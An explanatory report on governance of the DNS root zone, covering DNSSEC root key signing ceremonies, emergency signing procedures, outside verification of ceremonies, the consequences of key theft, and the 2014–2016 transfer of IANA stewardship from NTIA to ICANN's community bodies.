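ICANNWiki's *Trusted Community Representative* says that ICANN cannot use the key without crypto officers "in normal operations". The qualification matters because IANA has procedures for forcing open its own safes and deposit boxes when locks break or people lose keys or die. If nobody has the combination of a safe, staff break it open, check the contents, and repair or replace the lock or door. If an officer's tenant key is unavailable, they force the deposit box, check the contents, and fit a new lock or assign another box. In both cases a ceremony administrator must run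 the work and an internal witness must watch in person. The procedure does not require an independent outsider to approve the work.

These rules cover maintenance. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) also lets staff sign without the officers. If officers are unavailable but a facility is accessible, PTI should first look for another date. If the existing signatures would expire before then, staff are to film the event, prepare attestations and drill the boxes if they cannot open them with keys. If there is time, officers may instead send their keys in tamper-evident packaging, as some did in 2020 when the pandemic kept them from travelling. Once enough officers can attend again, PTI holds another ceremony and issues new keys.

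Staff already control the rooms and safes, and the PIN is public, so drilling three boxes would give them everything else they need to activate an HSM, without any officer being dishonest. On the same assumptions as before, the chance of finding four suitable staff members is 90 in a million, about 260 times the figure with the officers included. If all the staff were following the same order, the officers' threshold would not stop them.

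The procedure does not say whether officers who refuse to attend count as "unavailable". If they do, a boycott could delay a signature but not prevent it. The practice statement requires stored signatures to last at least 33 days after a scheduled ceremony, so the officers would have roughly a month to make their objections public. Drilling would also leave damaged locks, and the procedure requires the event to be filmed. Outsiders would therefore probably find out about a forced opening, which is the officers' strongest protection against one.

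If neither facility is usable, PTI may generate a temporary KSK in an HSM elsewhere. Resolver operators would have to install this key as a new trust anchor, and could decline. A signature made after drilling the boxes would come from the existing KSK, so resolvers would accept it like any other.

### The committee that writes the rules

The Root Zone KSK Operator Policy Management Authority, a committee of PTI and ICANN representatives, controls the practice statement. According to IANA's *Policies and Procedures*, it also reviews 16 supporting documents each year, including the rules on physical security, personnel and disaster recovery. The volunteers have no seats of their own on the committee.

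The committee invites the public to propose amendments and gives notice of those it considers desirable. It can skip the notice for amendments that it alone judges immaterial. It can make important changes at once if it thinks they are necessary to stop or prevent a security breach. Amendments take effect as soon as IANA publishes them. In April 2020, the committee added rules for producing signatures further in advance.

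After declaring a disaster, PTI may vary its procedural and technical controls without an amendment, but only as far as signing requires. Its management must consent, and PTI must document and communicate the changes. The practice statement does not require any crypto officer to consent.

The hardware limits what the committee can change by rewriting policy. An HSM configured to require three cards will not activate with two, regardless of the policy. But it cannot detect whether the people who unlocked the boxes came from outside ICANN, or whether anyone unlocked them at all. Those requirements exist only in documents that PTI and ICANN can change.

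## A signing ceremony step by step, and how outsiders check it

To judge whether each use of the root key followed the rules, outsiders rely on what they see at the ceremony and on the records that IANA publishes. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) collects those records for the ceremony held in El Segundo on 12 August 2026. The main purpose of that ceremony was to sign the keys that Verisign would need from October to December.

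### The quarterly schedule

The KSK is offline, so people must bring out an HSM and use it to renew the key's signatures, as NLnet Labs' *Supporting DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies* explains. Many top-level domain operators hold similar ceremonies.

A root ceremony normally covers one calendar quarter. IANA's key management procedure divides the quarter into nine slots of ten days and stretches the last slot if the quarter is longer than 90 days. Each slot has its own set of public keys, and the KSK signs all nine sets at the ceremony. A signature is valid for 21 days from the start of its slot, so it overlaps the next one by 11 days. These are the dates for the last quarter of 2026:

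| Slot | Planned use | Signature expires | Verisign's keys (ZSKs) in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–10 October | 22 October | Previous and current |
| 2 | 11–20 October | 1 November | Current |
| 3 | 21–30 October | 11 November | Current |
| 4 | 31 October–9 November | 21 November | Current |
| 5 | 10–19 November | 1 December | Current |
| 6 | 20–29 November | 11 December | Current |
| 7 | 30 November–9 December | 21 December | Current |
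| 8 | 10–19 December | 31 December | Current |
| 9 | 20–31 December | 10 January | Current and next |

Verisign changes its ZSK every quarter. The new key is published in slot 9 of the quarter before it starts signing, and the old key stays published through slot 1 of the quarter after it stops, so resolvers with a stored copy of either key can still check signatures. The KSK can also change between slots. Its October 2026 replacement took effect on the 11th because slot 2 began that day.

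### If no ceremony could take place

IANA must schedule each ceremony at least 33 days before the quarter it covers. According to *DNSSEC Information*, the next one is set for 12 November 2026 and will sign keys for the first quarter of 2027, which makes the deadline 29 November. IANA usually keeps the day after each ceremony free in case the ceremony fails. It could also use the other facility or, as a last resort, the emergency procedure for signing without officers.

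An officer who wrote for APNIC was worried because both facilities are in the United States. If the U.S. government restricted access, representatives from other countries might be unable to do their job at either one. The officer asked whether ICANN should build another facility abroad, perhaps near its offices in Geneva or Singapore.

If nobody produced new signatures, Verisign could keep publishing the set from slot 9 until its signature expired at the start of 10 January 2027. Validating resolvers that fetched the root's keys after that would class them as bogus. As the records stored by these resolvers expired, they would return errors for every name, including names in unsigned domains, because they rely on the root's signatures to learn which top-level domains are unsigned. Resolvers that do not validate would keep working. Operators of validating resolvers could restore service by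 turning validation off, but this would also remove the protection against forgery.

Ceremonies sometimes take place with little time to spare before the quarter they cover. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists the ceremony for the first quarter of 2024 on 30 November 2023, 32 days before the quarter began. That was one day later than the 2022 edition of the procedure allows, although the stored signatures would last almost six more weeks.

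### From Verisign's request to the signed response

Foley, who manages cryptographic keys at IANA, announced the date of ceremony 62 on 31 March, more than four months ahead (Foley, 2026). A month or two before each ceremony, Verisign prepares a key signing request, a file that lists the set of public keys for each of the nine slots. Each set also carries a signature from every ZSK in it, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Software Maintenance Procedure* (2025). These signatures prove that Verisign has the matching private keys. IANA's staff compute a hash of the file and confirm it with Verisign by telephone or another separate channel.

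The scripts for ceremonies follow the same basic order:

1. **Opening the safes.** The two safe security controllers open the safes. Staff take out an HSM, a laptop and the laptop's operating system, which is on a separate disc or card. The officers open their deposit boxes with the administrator and remove their smartcards. Participants check the seals and serial numbers on the tamper-evident bags.
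2. **Starting the equipment.** Staff start the laptop from the separate operating system and connect it to the HSM with one cable for data and another for recording the HSM's activity. Three officers' cards activate the HSM.
3. **Loading the request.** Staff plug in a USB drive that holds Verisign's request. The signing program checks the file, including the proof that Verisign has the private keys and a link to the previous quarter's response. It then displays the dates and ZSKs for each slot.
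4. **Checking the hash.** A Verisign representative reads out the hash of the request that Verisign sent, and everyone compares it with the one on the screen.
5. **Signing.** The administrator tells the program to proceed, and the HSM signs the nine sets. The program saves the result, called the signed key response, to a USB drive.
6. **Closing the safes.** Staff deactivate the HSM. The equipment and cards go into signed, sealed bags and back into the safes before any participant may leave.
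7. **Returning the response.** IANA sends the response to Verisign, usually the next day. Verisign checks it and loads it into the system that publishes the root zone.

The August ceremony was due to begin at 1 p.m. Its log file names show that recording of the HSM's activity started at 2.12 p.m. and that the signing program ran at 3.01, 3.07, 3.12 and 3.17. It ran four times because the KSK was about to change. One run produced a response that moved the replacement forward, one produced a response that extended the existing stage, and two produced responses that allowed the replacement to be rolled back. An officer who described an earlier ceremony for LACNIC (2025), the Latin American internet address registry, said the group had to prepare for emergencies such as withdrawing the new key. Staff also destroyed two old HSMs in August, and IANA published a certificate of their destruction.

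### Thirty-two words read aloud

The hash is 64 hexadecimal digits long, which would be tedious to read aloud and easy to get wrong, so the program turns each pair of digits into a word. Duane Wessels of Verisign, writing for CircleID, gave the example of a 2022 request whose hash began ADCE9749. The Verisign representative would read this as "ringbolt sardonic preshrunk dinosaur" and continue for another 28 words. Words of two and three syllables alternate, so listeners are likely to notice if the speaker skips one.

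Before the reading, the representative must prove their identity and that they work for Verisign. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Software Maintenance Procedure* (2022) requires the program to stop if the operator does not confirm the hash.

If someone at IANA had replaced Verisign's file with one containing their own ZSK, the words on the screen would differ from those the representative read out. But the check cannot show whether Verisign's original file was legitimate, and it works only if the laptop displays the hash of the file it actually signs.

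IANA's procedure accepts either the reading or an automatic check that links the request to the previous one. If that link is missing, staff may override the check after confirming the file with a known source through another channel.

### What the records could reveal

| Record or check | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Draft and annotated scripts | A step that staff skipped, added or changed | Activity outside the ceremony |
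| Live stream and camera footage | Someone swapping or mishandling equipment | What happens inside the laptop and the HSM |
| Numbers on tamper-evident bags | A different bag from the one used last time | A bag that someone opened and resealed without a trace |
| Signing software and its hash | A laptop with different software | A flaw in the published software or in the HSM |
| Signing and equipment logs | An extra signing run, or a ZSK that Verisign did not request | Any use of the key while nothing was recording |
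| Outside witnesses | A damaged seal or an unexplained departure from the script | Anything they do not know how to recognise |

IANA publishes a draft of the script before each ceremony and an annotated copy afterwards. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59* (2025) advises observers to read the draft before they watch. The annotated copy adds the witnesses' initials and the time of each step. In slides about the ceremonies, the crypto officer Ondřej Filip recorded that one in May 2022 had a 54-page script and took 14 people six hours. Another, in April 2023, had a 44-page script and took 19 people three and a half hours.

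The evidence appears well before the signatures come into use. Foley (2025), in *Root DNSSEC KSK Ceremony 58 Materials*, announced the release of the files on 24 July 2025, eight days after the ceremony. The signatures were for the quarter that began on 1 October, so anyone who found a problem had more than two months to raise it. That delay helps against mistakes and a bad key in the official response, but it would not help against an intruder who made a secret signature and used it immediately.

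Anyone can download the laptop's software and compare its hash with the one IANA publishes. The version IANA introduced at ceremony 57 in April 2025 was still in use in August 2026, so a specialist who had examined it once could recognise it by its hash at later ceremonies. Few people would examine it, but one competent, independent person could expose a problem.

Some published footage shows work that doesn't involve activating an HSM. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) includes scripts and video of maintenance on both Culpeper safes the day before the signing. These records help outsiders check the work, since opening the safes between ceremonies would otherwise be an obvious opportunity to tamper with their contents.

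An intact bag with the right number makes tampering less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the bag itself may be flawed. IANA's procedure recommends that recovery key share holders who take over a share get a new bag if the old one has visible wear or "known vulnerabilities".

### What the officers see and do

Crypto officers attend the ceremony but do not work for IANA, so the public can ask them about what they saw. One officer, writing for APNIC, described checking bags, seals and serial numbers and watching to confirm that staff followed each step. The officers do not handle the root key. ICANN's staff carry out the signing, and everyone discusses the lessons afterwards. One discussion led to a plastic shield that hides the contacts on an SD card.

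In *15 Years Safeguarding the Internet Root*, Martinez Cagnazzo (2025) also described the officer's task as witnessing and confirming proper use of the KSK. He had served at the western facility since 2010. His account and APNIC's are both favorable to the ceremonies and the people who run them. Their views have some value because both volunteers have watched the process closely, but IANA selected them, and neither account is an independent investigation.

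Other outsiders can attend as external witnesses, though the room has space for only a few. These witnesses must have a staff escort throughout and cannot stop the ceremony. When something unexpected happens, the ceremony administrator alone decides what to do, after consulting the internal witness, who is also a staff member. The officers have no vote, but the policy does not allow the HSM to remain active unless at least three of them stay.

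### Script exceptions and the annual audit

IANA uses "exception" for an unplanned event during a ceremony, such as a software failure or a faulty card. Staff must document every exception and treat it as an incident. Exceptions are common. The officer who wrote for LACNIC said that ceremony 57 was the first without one since they took the post two years earlier.

Auditors also use the word "exception", but they mean something more serious, which is that a control did not work as the organisation said it would. IANA (2026) reported a sixteenth consecutive audit of the root KSK without an exception, for the period to 30 November 2025. Those audits include the year in which a safe lock failed and delayed a ceremony. An audit can therefore find no exceptions in a year with serious practical problems, provided the organisation dealt with them under its controls.

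ICANN hires an outside firm for the audit, as is normal for a System and Organization Controls (SOC) audit. The firm sends a representative to observe the ceremonies, according to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*. The SOC 3 report is a public summary that gives the auditor's opinion but leaves out the detailed tests. Its value to outsiders depends on the auditor's professional independence, since ICANN is the client and readers cannot repeat the work.

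The KSK audit covers ICANN's controls over that key. It does not cover Verisign's handling of the ZSK or whether ICANN made the right decision about who should run a country's domain. A separate SOC 3 audit, in its second year in 2025, covers the systems that maintain IANA's registries, but it also examines controls rather than the fairness of decisions.

ICANN and PTI also write the rules that the KSK auditor checks them against. If staff drilled open the officers' boxes in an emergency and followed the written procedure, the auditor might record no exception.

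### Approving keys without approving the root zone

In February 2026, officers at IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026) helped sign the ZSK for April to June. Verisign could then use that key to sign the .circle fingerprint added on 29 June without again asking the officers, who did not need to know in advance that anyone would request the change.

The same would have been true of a harmful change. At a ceremony, officers see the dates and identifying numbers of Verisign's keys, but not the records that Verisign will sign with those keys, most of which may not yet exist.

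Officers who disagreed with a decision about one country's domain could refuse to attend the next ceremony, but they could not block that entry. The signatures Verisign already holds would remain valid for the rest of the quarter. A boycott long enough to have an effect would threaten every domain in the root zone. The officers' veto is therefore slow and much too broad for disputes over individual entries, and is better suited to a case in which ICANN or Verisign had become untrustworthy as a whole.

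### What a thief could do with the root key

A thief with a copy of the private KSK could certify their own ZSK and forge every link below it. They could also redirect customers of a bank with a .com address without forging the whole chain, by using the new ZSK to sign a record stating that .com has no fingerprint in the root. A resolver that accepted this record would treat .com as unsigned and stop requiring signatures for the names in it.

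Neither method would change the real root zone, which Verisign would still sign and the root servers would still publish. The thief would have to get the false records to particular resolvers, for example by intercepting their traffic or diverting messages meant for the root servers. Customers' browsers would normally also check the bank's website certificate. The thief would need a false certificate to pass that check, and might get one by deceiving an issuer that uses the DNS to confirm who controls a website.

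A stolen ZSK would allow similar forgeries, but for a shorter time. The thief would need a signed set of keys that included the stolen ZSK, and the signature on each set is valid for only 21 days. Even a thief who also stole all of Verisign's stored sets could use them only until the last signature expired.

A stolen KSK would work until resolvers stopped trusting it, which would take a long time. CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* reports that new root keys took about 500 days to pass 95% adoption in both replacements so far. Operators would probably act faster in an emergency, but an attacker could exploit those who did not.

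An intruder might not need to take the key. In one secret session with an active HSM, they could use their own software to sign a key set containing their own ZSK, with a signature valid for several years. They could then forge records without returning to the facility, so the rules about who may be present while an HSM is active matter as much as the barriers to copying the key.

A forged key set would contain a ZSK that did not appear in the ceremony logs. If the thief used the set widely, researchers who monitor the root's keys from many networks would probably notice. An attack on a single resolver would be harder to find because resolvers do not compare the keys they receive with IANA's logs. Someone would have to save the forged reply and examine it.

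### The story of the seven keyholders

The root key has groups of seven custodians, but none of them can use or restore it without ICANN's staff. A popular story exaggerates their power, claiming that seven people hold keys that can switch the internet off or on.

If every officer at both facilities refused to sign and the emergency procedure also failed, the damage would begin weeks later and affect users whose resolvers validate DNSSEC signatures. Cables and routers would still carry traffic, and the root servers would still answer queries.

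The share holders also could not restart the internet after a general failure, because a restored KSK can sign a list of keys but cannot repair a network or server. The DNS worked for more than two decades before anyone signed the root.

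## The plan to end United States oversight, 2014 to 2016

Until 1 October 2016, NTIA had to approve every change to the entries in the root zone. The volunteers at key ceremonies have never controlled individual entries. Between 2014 and 2016, the organisations that depend on IANA wrote a plan that ended NTIA's approvals and divided its other powers among several bodies in and around ICANN.

### NTIA's three powers

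NTIA chose who performed the IANA functions, authorised each change to the root zone, and approved changes to how the root zone was managed, such as the introduction of DNSSEC. NTIA's *IANA Stewardship Transition Proposal Assessment Report* (2016) traces this role to a 1997 directive in which President Clinton told the Commerce Department to privatise the DNS. Congress never made NTIA or any other agency responsible for the DNS, so NTIA argued that it could stop buying the IANA service whenever it no longer needed it.

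The IANA contract cost the government nothing. NTIA gave it to ICANN without competition in 2000 and signed further contracts in 2001, 2003 and 2006. It later put the work out to open bidding. NTIA cancelled one round in March 2012 because no bid met its requirements, so ICANN could not take renewal for granted, but it won the contract again that July.

NTIA's power over root zone changes was narrower. Before authorising a change, it checked only that ICANN had followed the established policies and procedures. NTIA called this a "procedural role" when it announced the transition, and said in its 2016 assessment that the job involved no discretion or judgment. It is not known to have refused any change. That record fits a clerical check, but it doesn't prove that the power had no influence, because ICANN had little reason to submit a change that it expected NTIA to reject.

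### The announcement of March 2014

On 14 March 2014 NTIA announced that it intended to hand over its role, and asked ICANN to bring together the people who would write a plan. The plan needed broad community support and had to meet four conditions:

- support and enhance the "multistakeholder model", in which companies, engineers, civil society groups and governments make policy together
- maintain the security, stability and resilience of the DNS
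- meet the needs of the customers and partners of the IANA services
- maintain the openness of the internet

NTIA also said it would reject any plan that replaced it with a government-led or intergovernmental organisation, which ruled out United Nations agencies such as the International Telecommunication Union. The checks on ICANN therefore had to come largely from the communities that already worked with it.

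The announcement came nine months after Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, began to disclose the agency's surveillance programmes. In October 2013 the heads of ICANN, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and eight other technical organisations met in Montevideo, criticised the surveillance, and called for faster internationalisation of ICANN and the IANA functions. The Internet Commerce Association, a trade group for domain name investors, wrote in *U.S. Plans to Relinquish IANA Contract in 2015* (2014) that events begun in Montevideo had already been expected to dominate ICANN's next meeting and that the announcement would reinforce that focus.

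NTIA presented its decision as the last step of a privatisation that began in 1998. The Snowden disclosures can therefore explain only why the United States acted in 2014, not why it planned to give up oversight, and the evidence that they affected the timing is mostly the order of events. They had no technical connection with the root zone, since approving changes to it did not let NTIA read anyone's traffic. But they made it harder for the United States to ask other countries to trust it not to misuse its role.

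### Three proposals in one document

On 8 September 2014, a coordination group known as the ICG asked the users of each IANA function to write their own proposal by 15 January 2015.

The IETF, whose standards need registries of protocol parameters, already had an agreement with ICANN and updated the service terms every year. *IANA ICG Response* (Lear and Housley, 2016), the IETF's transition proposal, kept that arrangement. According to NTIA's assessment, the IETF asked ICANN to acknowledge that the registries were in the public domain and that ICANN would cooperate if the work moved to another operator.

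The five regional registries that distribute internet addresses wanted ICANN to keep running the numbering services under a new contract with them. A committee with members from each region would help the registries review ICANN's performance.

The **names** proposal was the hardest to write. ICANN both hosts policymaking for domain names and carries out the policy, and without NTIA the contract would have no outside party. In ICG's combined *Proposal to Transition the Stewardship of the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA)* (2016), the names proposal takes up 125 pages, the numbers proposal 30 and the protocols proposal 23.

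The ICG checked that each proposal was complete, had broad support and met NTIA's conditions, and that the three could work together. According to Digital Watch's *IANA transition and ICANN accountability*, the group announced on 29 October 2015 that it had finished except for one item. The names community had made its proposal conditional on a separate plan to give the community power over ICANN's board, and another working group was still writing that plan. NTIA had already extended the IANA contract by a year, to 30 September 2016. ICANN's *IANA Stewardship Transition Proposal from ICG* (2016) records that the board accepted the ICG's document on 10 March 2016 and agreed to send it to NTIA.

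NTIA counted more than 26,000 hours of work, 33,000 emails and 600 meetings and calls that went into the plan. It had written the conditions for ending its own role itself. With other American agencies, it turned those conditions into detailed questions, applied them to each proposal, and concluded in June 2016 that the plan met every condition. It also had a panel of corporate governance experts review the plan for ICANN's accountability, and they found it consistent with sound governance principles.

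### The bodies that took over

Two of ICANN's policy-making groups, each acting through a council, have most of the power over PTI. The Country Code Names Supporting Organization (ccNSO) represents the managers of country domains. The Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO) makes policy for domains such as .com and includes registries, other businesses and civil society groups.

| Mechanism | Who can start it | Threshold | Use by December 2026 |
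|---|---|---|---|
| Customer Standing Committee | Nobody needs to; it is permanent | None for monitoring | In operation |
| Periodic function review | ICANN's board, at least every five years | None | Two completed |
| Special function review | The ccNSO and GNSO councils | A supermajority of each | None known |
| Separation of the naming functions from PTI | A function review team | Supermajorities of both councils and approval by ICANN's board, at two stages | PTI is still the operator |
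| Root Zone Evolution Review Committee | Its members, PTI or the Customer Standing Committee | Consensus, then approval by ICANN's board | Several recommendations |
| Verisign's contract | ICANN and Verisign | Agreement of both | In force since October 2016 |
| Empowered Community | Any one of its five members | Three or four of the five, with no more than one objecting | Approved bylaw changes in July 2026 |

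### PTI and its reviewers

ICANN set up PTI as a separate company in 2016 to separate the people who run the naming functions from those who make naming policy, and to let the community replace the operator without dismantling ICANN. The separation is mostly legal. *Draft ICANN Bylaws Sections 16-19* (2016), by Sidley, the law firm that helped write the new rules, described PTI as a California non-profit corporation with ICANN as its only member. ICANN's contract for the naming functions is therefore with its own affiliate, and ICANN has less incentive to enforce it than NTIA had, so the plan gave PTI's customers ways to intervene.

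The Customer Standing Committee checks PTI's performance against the contract. Under its rules, reproduced in *Notice of Board Approval of ICANN Fundamental Bylaws Amendments* (Jeffrey, 2026), the committee has two members from generic domain registries, two from country domains and a liaison from PTI. Other groups, including governments, may also send liaisons. If PTI does not correct a problem, the committee can take it to the ccNSO and GNSO, but cannot order a review itself.

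IANA naming function reviews look at the contract as well as the service. ICANN convened the first review on 16 September 2018. The review team finished on 27 January 2021 and proposed an amendment to the contract, according to ICANN's *First IANA Naming Function Review*. ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review (IFR2)* reports that the board approved the second review's four recommendations on 14 September 2025, and that a planning group gave all four the highest priority in January 2026.

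A draft of the second team's final report, ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review* (2025), made a recommendation about the root key: ICANN should name the policy authority for DNSSEC in the contract. The team also found that amendments to the contract had already dealt with some of its concerns but were not immediately obvious. Ordinary domain managers would probably have more trouble following the amendments than the team did, since it was appointed to study the contract.

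Commenters on the second review asked for a recommendation on HSM security. ICANN's *IANA Naming Function Review 2* (2025) reports that the team considered this beyond its scope and thought the appropriate authorities in ICANN should handle it. The main outside review of PTI therefore does not cover the root key's hardware. Since the Commerce Department's oversight ended, PTI and ICANN alone have controlled the rules for managing the key.

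### Root zone changes without NTIA

The names proposal dropped NTIA's approval of individual changes altogether, on the grounds that it added little to security. PTI now sends changes directly to Verisign. An improper change no longer has to get past a government official, although that official checked only whether ICANN had followed procedure.

The plan kept a form of approval for major changes to the design and operation of the root zone. ICANN's board now decides on these changes on the advice of the Root Zone Evolution Review Committee, which includes people from PTI, Verisign, the IETF and the root server operators. In 2021, for example, the committee recommended adding a checksum that lets anyone test whether a copy of the whole root zone is intact, and the root zone has included one since 2023.

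Removing NTIA also meant changing the software that passed requests between the organisations. ICANN and Verisign proposed a way to do this in August 2015 at NTIA's request. Domain Mondo (2016), a blog relaying a Politico report, wrote in June 2016 that 60 days of testing had produced no errors. NTIA wanted a progress report by 12 August to help it decide whether to extend the contract again. NTIA let the contract expire on schedule, after a last-minute lawsuit failed to stop the transfer.

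Verisign and ICANN had both answered to the Commerce Department for their work on the root zone. In September 2016 Verisign signed a contract with ICANN, with an initial term of eight years, to replace its agreement with the department. Verisign still maintains the root zone file, but it now answers to ICANN, whose affiliate sends it the changes.

### The Empowered Community

NTIA could have declined to renew ICANN's contract if ICANN had behaved badly. To replace that threat, the accountability plan created the Empowered Community, a legal body with powers over ICANN's board. Its five members are the ccNSO, the GNSO, and groups that represent the address registries, individual internet users and governments.

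Any member can petition to use one of these powers. If a second member supports the petition, ICANN holds a forum where the community and the board try to settle the dispute. The members then have 21 days to decide. NTIA's assessment gives the thresholds:

- **Four of the five** can reject a budget, reject a board decision about reviews of the naming functions, or remove the whole board.
- **Three of the five** can begin a binding independent review, remove one director, reject a change to the standard bylaws, or approve a change to the fundamental bylaws.

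Two objections defeat any of these decisions. Two members can also block action by doing nothing when the threshold is four, but not when it is three.

Governments have one place in five, so they cannot use or block a power alone. ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) limit them further. If the board has acted on the governments' consensus advice, their representatives cannot vote on a challenge to that action, and most decisions in such a challenge that would otherwise need four supporters need only three. The bylaws also bar government officials from serving as directors. The governments' one advantage over the other groups is that the board needs a 60% vote to reject their consensus advice.

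The community formally appoints 15 of the 16 directors, although it must accept whomever the nominating groups choose. The remaining director is ICANN's president, whom the community cannot remove. Before taking office, each of the other directors signs a letter of resignation that takes effect when the community tells ICANN it has removed that director. If ICANN ignored the decision, the community could sue, and the bylaws forbid ICANN to argue that the community has no legal standing as a person.

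Rejecting a budget has milder consequences. A temporary "caretaker" budget replaces the rejected one until the board adopts a budget that the community does not reject. IANA has its own budget, so the community can reject ICANN's general budget without cutting the money for the root zone.

The plan distinguished ICANN's ordinary bylaws from its fundamental ones, such as those on its mission and accountability. The board can change an ordinary bylaw by a two-thirds vote unless the community rejects the change. Changing a fundamental bylaw requires a three-quarters vote of the board and the community's approval.

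The community has used this last power several times. NRO (2023), a notice from the address registries' joint organisation, put changes to the rules on function reviews and separation before its members. In 2026 the board proposed further changes to the oversight of PTI. The Empowered Community Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2026), dated 3 July, lists four members in favour, one more than required. The governments' group was the only member not listed.

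Those changes made scheduled oversight less frequent. According to CADE's *ASO supports ICANN bylaw changes on IANA naming function reviews* (2026), reviews of the Customer Standing Committee's effectiveness moved from every three years to every five. The five years between function reviews now run from the previous team's final report instead of the date that team was convened. The old rule would have required a third function review by about September 2028, but the new one allows ICANN to wait until 2030. This avoids starting a new review soon after a long one has ended, but it also gives problems more time to develop. The community is not known to have rejected a budget or removed a director.

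### How the community could replace PTI

Suppose PTI began taking weeks to process urgent changes for country domains, and complaints had no effect. The managers of those domains could not simply take their business elsewhere, since there is only one root zone. Removing the naming functions from PTI would take these steps:

1. **Complaint.** The Customer Standing Committee records the missed targets and tries to get PTI to correct them. If PTI fails, the committee takes the problem to the ccNSO and GNSO.
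2. **Special review.** The two councils consult the other groups and the public. A supermajority of each must then approve a special review. For the GNSO this means two-thirds of both houses of its council, or three-quarters of one and a majority of the other, so either house can stop the process.
3. **Findings.** The review team may recommend a smaller remedy, such as an amendment to the contract. If it thinks PTI may have to go, it recommends a separation working group.
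4. **Working group.** A supermajority of each council and then ICANN's board must agree to create the group. Its members must be different people from the review team, apart from the Customer Standing Committee's liaison.
5. **Choice of remedy.** The group meets in public and decides by consensus, which the bylaws define as most members agreeing while a small minority may dissent. It could recommend inviting bids from other operators.
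6. **Approval.** Both councils vote again by supermajority, and the board must approve the result. An approved recommendation overrides any bylaw that conflicts with it.
7. **Transfer.** ICANN moves the naming functions to the new operator.

The process needs six supermajority votes, three in each council, and two approvals from the board of ICANN, which owns PTI. GNSO (2016), the final report of a team that worked out how the GNSO would use its new powers, lists all three of the GNSO council's votes as supermajority decisions. If the board refused at step 4 or step 6, four members of the Empowered Community could make it reconsider, but they could not decide for it. They would then have to turn to independent review or the courts, or replace the board.

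These steps protect PTI from a temporary majority or a single angry government. They also make replacement very slow, since a periodic review alone has taken more than two years. NTIA needed no such agreement and could have given the contract to another bidder when the term ended. The address registries and the IETF can move their own functions more easily because each has a direct agreement with ICANN.

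Moving the naming functions would raise a further problem because the operator also manages the root key. The community could end PTI's contract by vote, but a new operator could not sign for the root until it had a key that resolvers trusted. It could take over the HSMs with ICANN's help, or generate a new key and wait for resolvers to adopt it, which took more than a year in both earlier replacements.

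## The arguments over the transfer and how they have fared

When NTIA's contract with ICANN expired on 30 September 2016, the United States lost its power to give the IANA functions to another operator. Supporters of the transition thought that power was of little use to the country and that holding it hurt the country diplomatically. Opponents thought it restrained ICANN and kept other governments from taking control. Events since then have tested some of both sides' predictions.

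### The case for giving up the role

Supporters described NTIA's approvals as mostly clerical. *Department of Commerce* (2016), a legal opinion for Congress by its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), likewise describes NTIA as authorising changes "without exercising policy judgment" over them.

The United States had only a small role, but no other government had one like it. Kehl (2015) told a House committee there was broad agreement that the internet's core infrastructure should not be under any one country's exclusive jurisdiction. She saw the transition as formal recognition that the internet was "truly a global public trust". Supporters also feared that rival governments would demand a similar role. The United States could hardly tell them to stay out of the root zone while keeping its own place there.

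Another worry was that the root would split. GAO pointed out that no institution enforces the internet's shared standards, so anyone can stop following them, at the risk of losing contact with everyone who still does. A large country that distrusted American oversight could tell its network operators to use a different root zone, and the same name might then lead to different websites in different countries. Ending the approvals would remove one reason for a country to do this.

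The shared root has remained intact since 2016, as it had before, so its survival is weak evidence for the transition. Some governments still want more independence. In 2019 Russia passed a "sovereign internet" law that provides for a national domain name system.

A wide coalition supported the transfer. The Internet Society filed its *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2016) in the lawsuit over the transition with Mozilla, the civil liberties group Access Now, several technology trade associations and four individuals, including Alissa Cooper, who had chaired the ICG. They told the court that the plaintiffs had "severe misunderstandings" of the IANA functions. They knew the system well, but some also stood to gain influence, such as the American Registry for Internet Numbers, which belongs to one of the five groups in the Empowered Community.

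The supporters' claims that NTIA's role was only clerical and that rival governments resented it are in some tension, since a purely clerical role gave those governments little to resent. NTIA's routine work was modest, but in a crisis it could have withheld an approval or looked for another operator. Foreign governments had reason to fear that power, and American opponents of the transition wanted to keep it.

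### The case for keeping it

Many opponents saw American oversight as a protection for free expression. Stephen Miller, then an adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign, said in 2016 that it had kept the internet "free and open without government censorship". CircleID's *ICANN's Ultimate Demise?* reproduces his statement, in which he also warned that President Obama would cede control to "countries like China and Russia". On this view, only NTIA could be relied on to stop a group of censoring governments from using the root zone against speech they disliked.

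Supporters replied that governments would hold only one of the five places in the Empowered Community, and that NTIA had ruled out any government-led replacement from the start. The objection also applied to less censorship than Miller suggested. Governments usually censor the internet by ordering companies within their borders to block websites. NTIA's approvals never prevented that, so ending them gave censors no new power at home. Censorship through the root zone would be much cruder, because deleting an entry there removes an entire top-level domain for everyone.

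The objection about ICANN's conduct was harder to answer. GAO noted that NTIA and the internet community had themselves called the government's role an "accountability backstop" and a "safety net". The Heritage Foundation's *The Proposed Transfer of the IANA Function to ICANN* described the old system as run by three cooperating parties, ICANN, NTIA and Verisign. Removing NTIA would leave only ICANN and Verisign, and one would be under contract to the other.

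Lawfare's *The IANA Transition at Five* (2021) sets out worries that its author had raised with the Senate in 2016. These included that authoritarian governments would gain influence and that ICANN would serve the domain name registries, whose fees pay for much of its work. Another was that the Empowered Community would be a "paper tiger", because its members were so varied and had no experience of acting together. Supporters could point to the Community's legal powers over budgets, bylaws and directors, but in 2016 nobody had used them.

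Opponents also argued that a mistake would be permanent. Miller said that internet freedom, once lost, could not be recovered. The Senate witness proposed a trial period before the United States committed itself. According to Domain Mondo's *IANA Transition's Unanswered Questions Require An Extension?* (2016), others wanted to extend the IANA contract, including Berin Szoka of TechFreedom and Paul Rosenzweig and Brett Schaefer of the Heritage Foundation.

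A trial would have shown whether the new bodies worked while NTIA could still intervene, but it could not have fully tested them, because ICANN would have behaved well under NTIA's oversight. NTIA had already extended the contract once, and another delay would have encouraged the suspicion that the United States never meant to give up its oversight.

### Critics who wanted ICANN out of California

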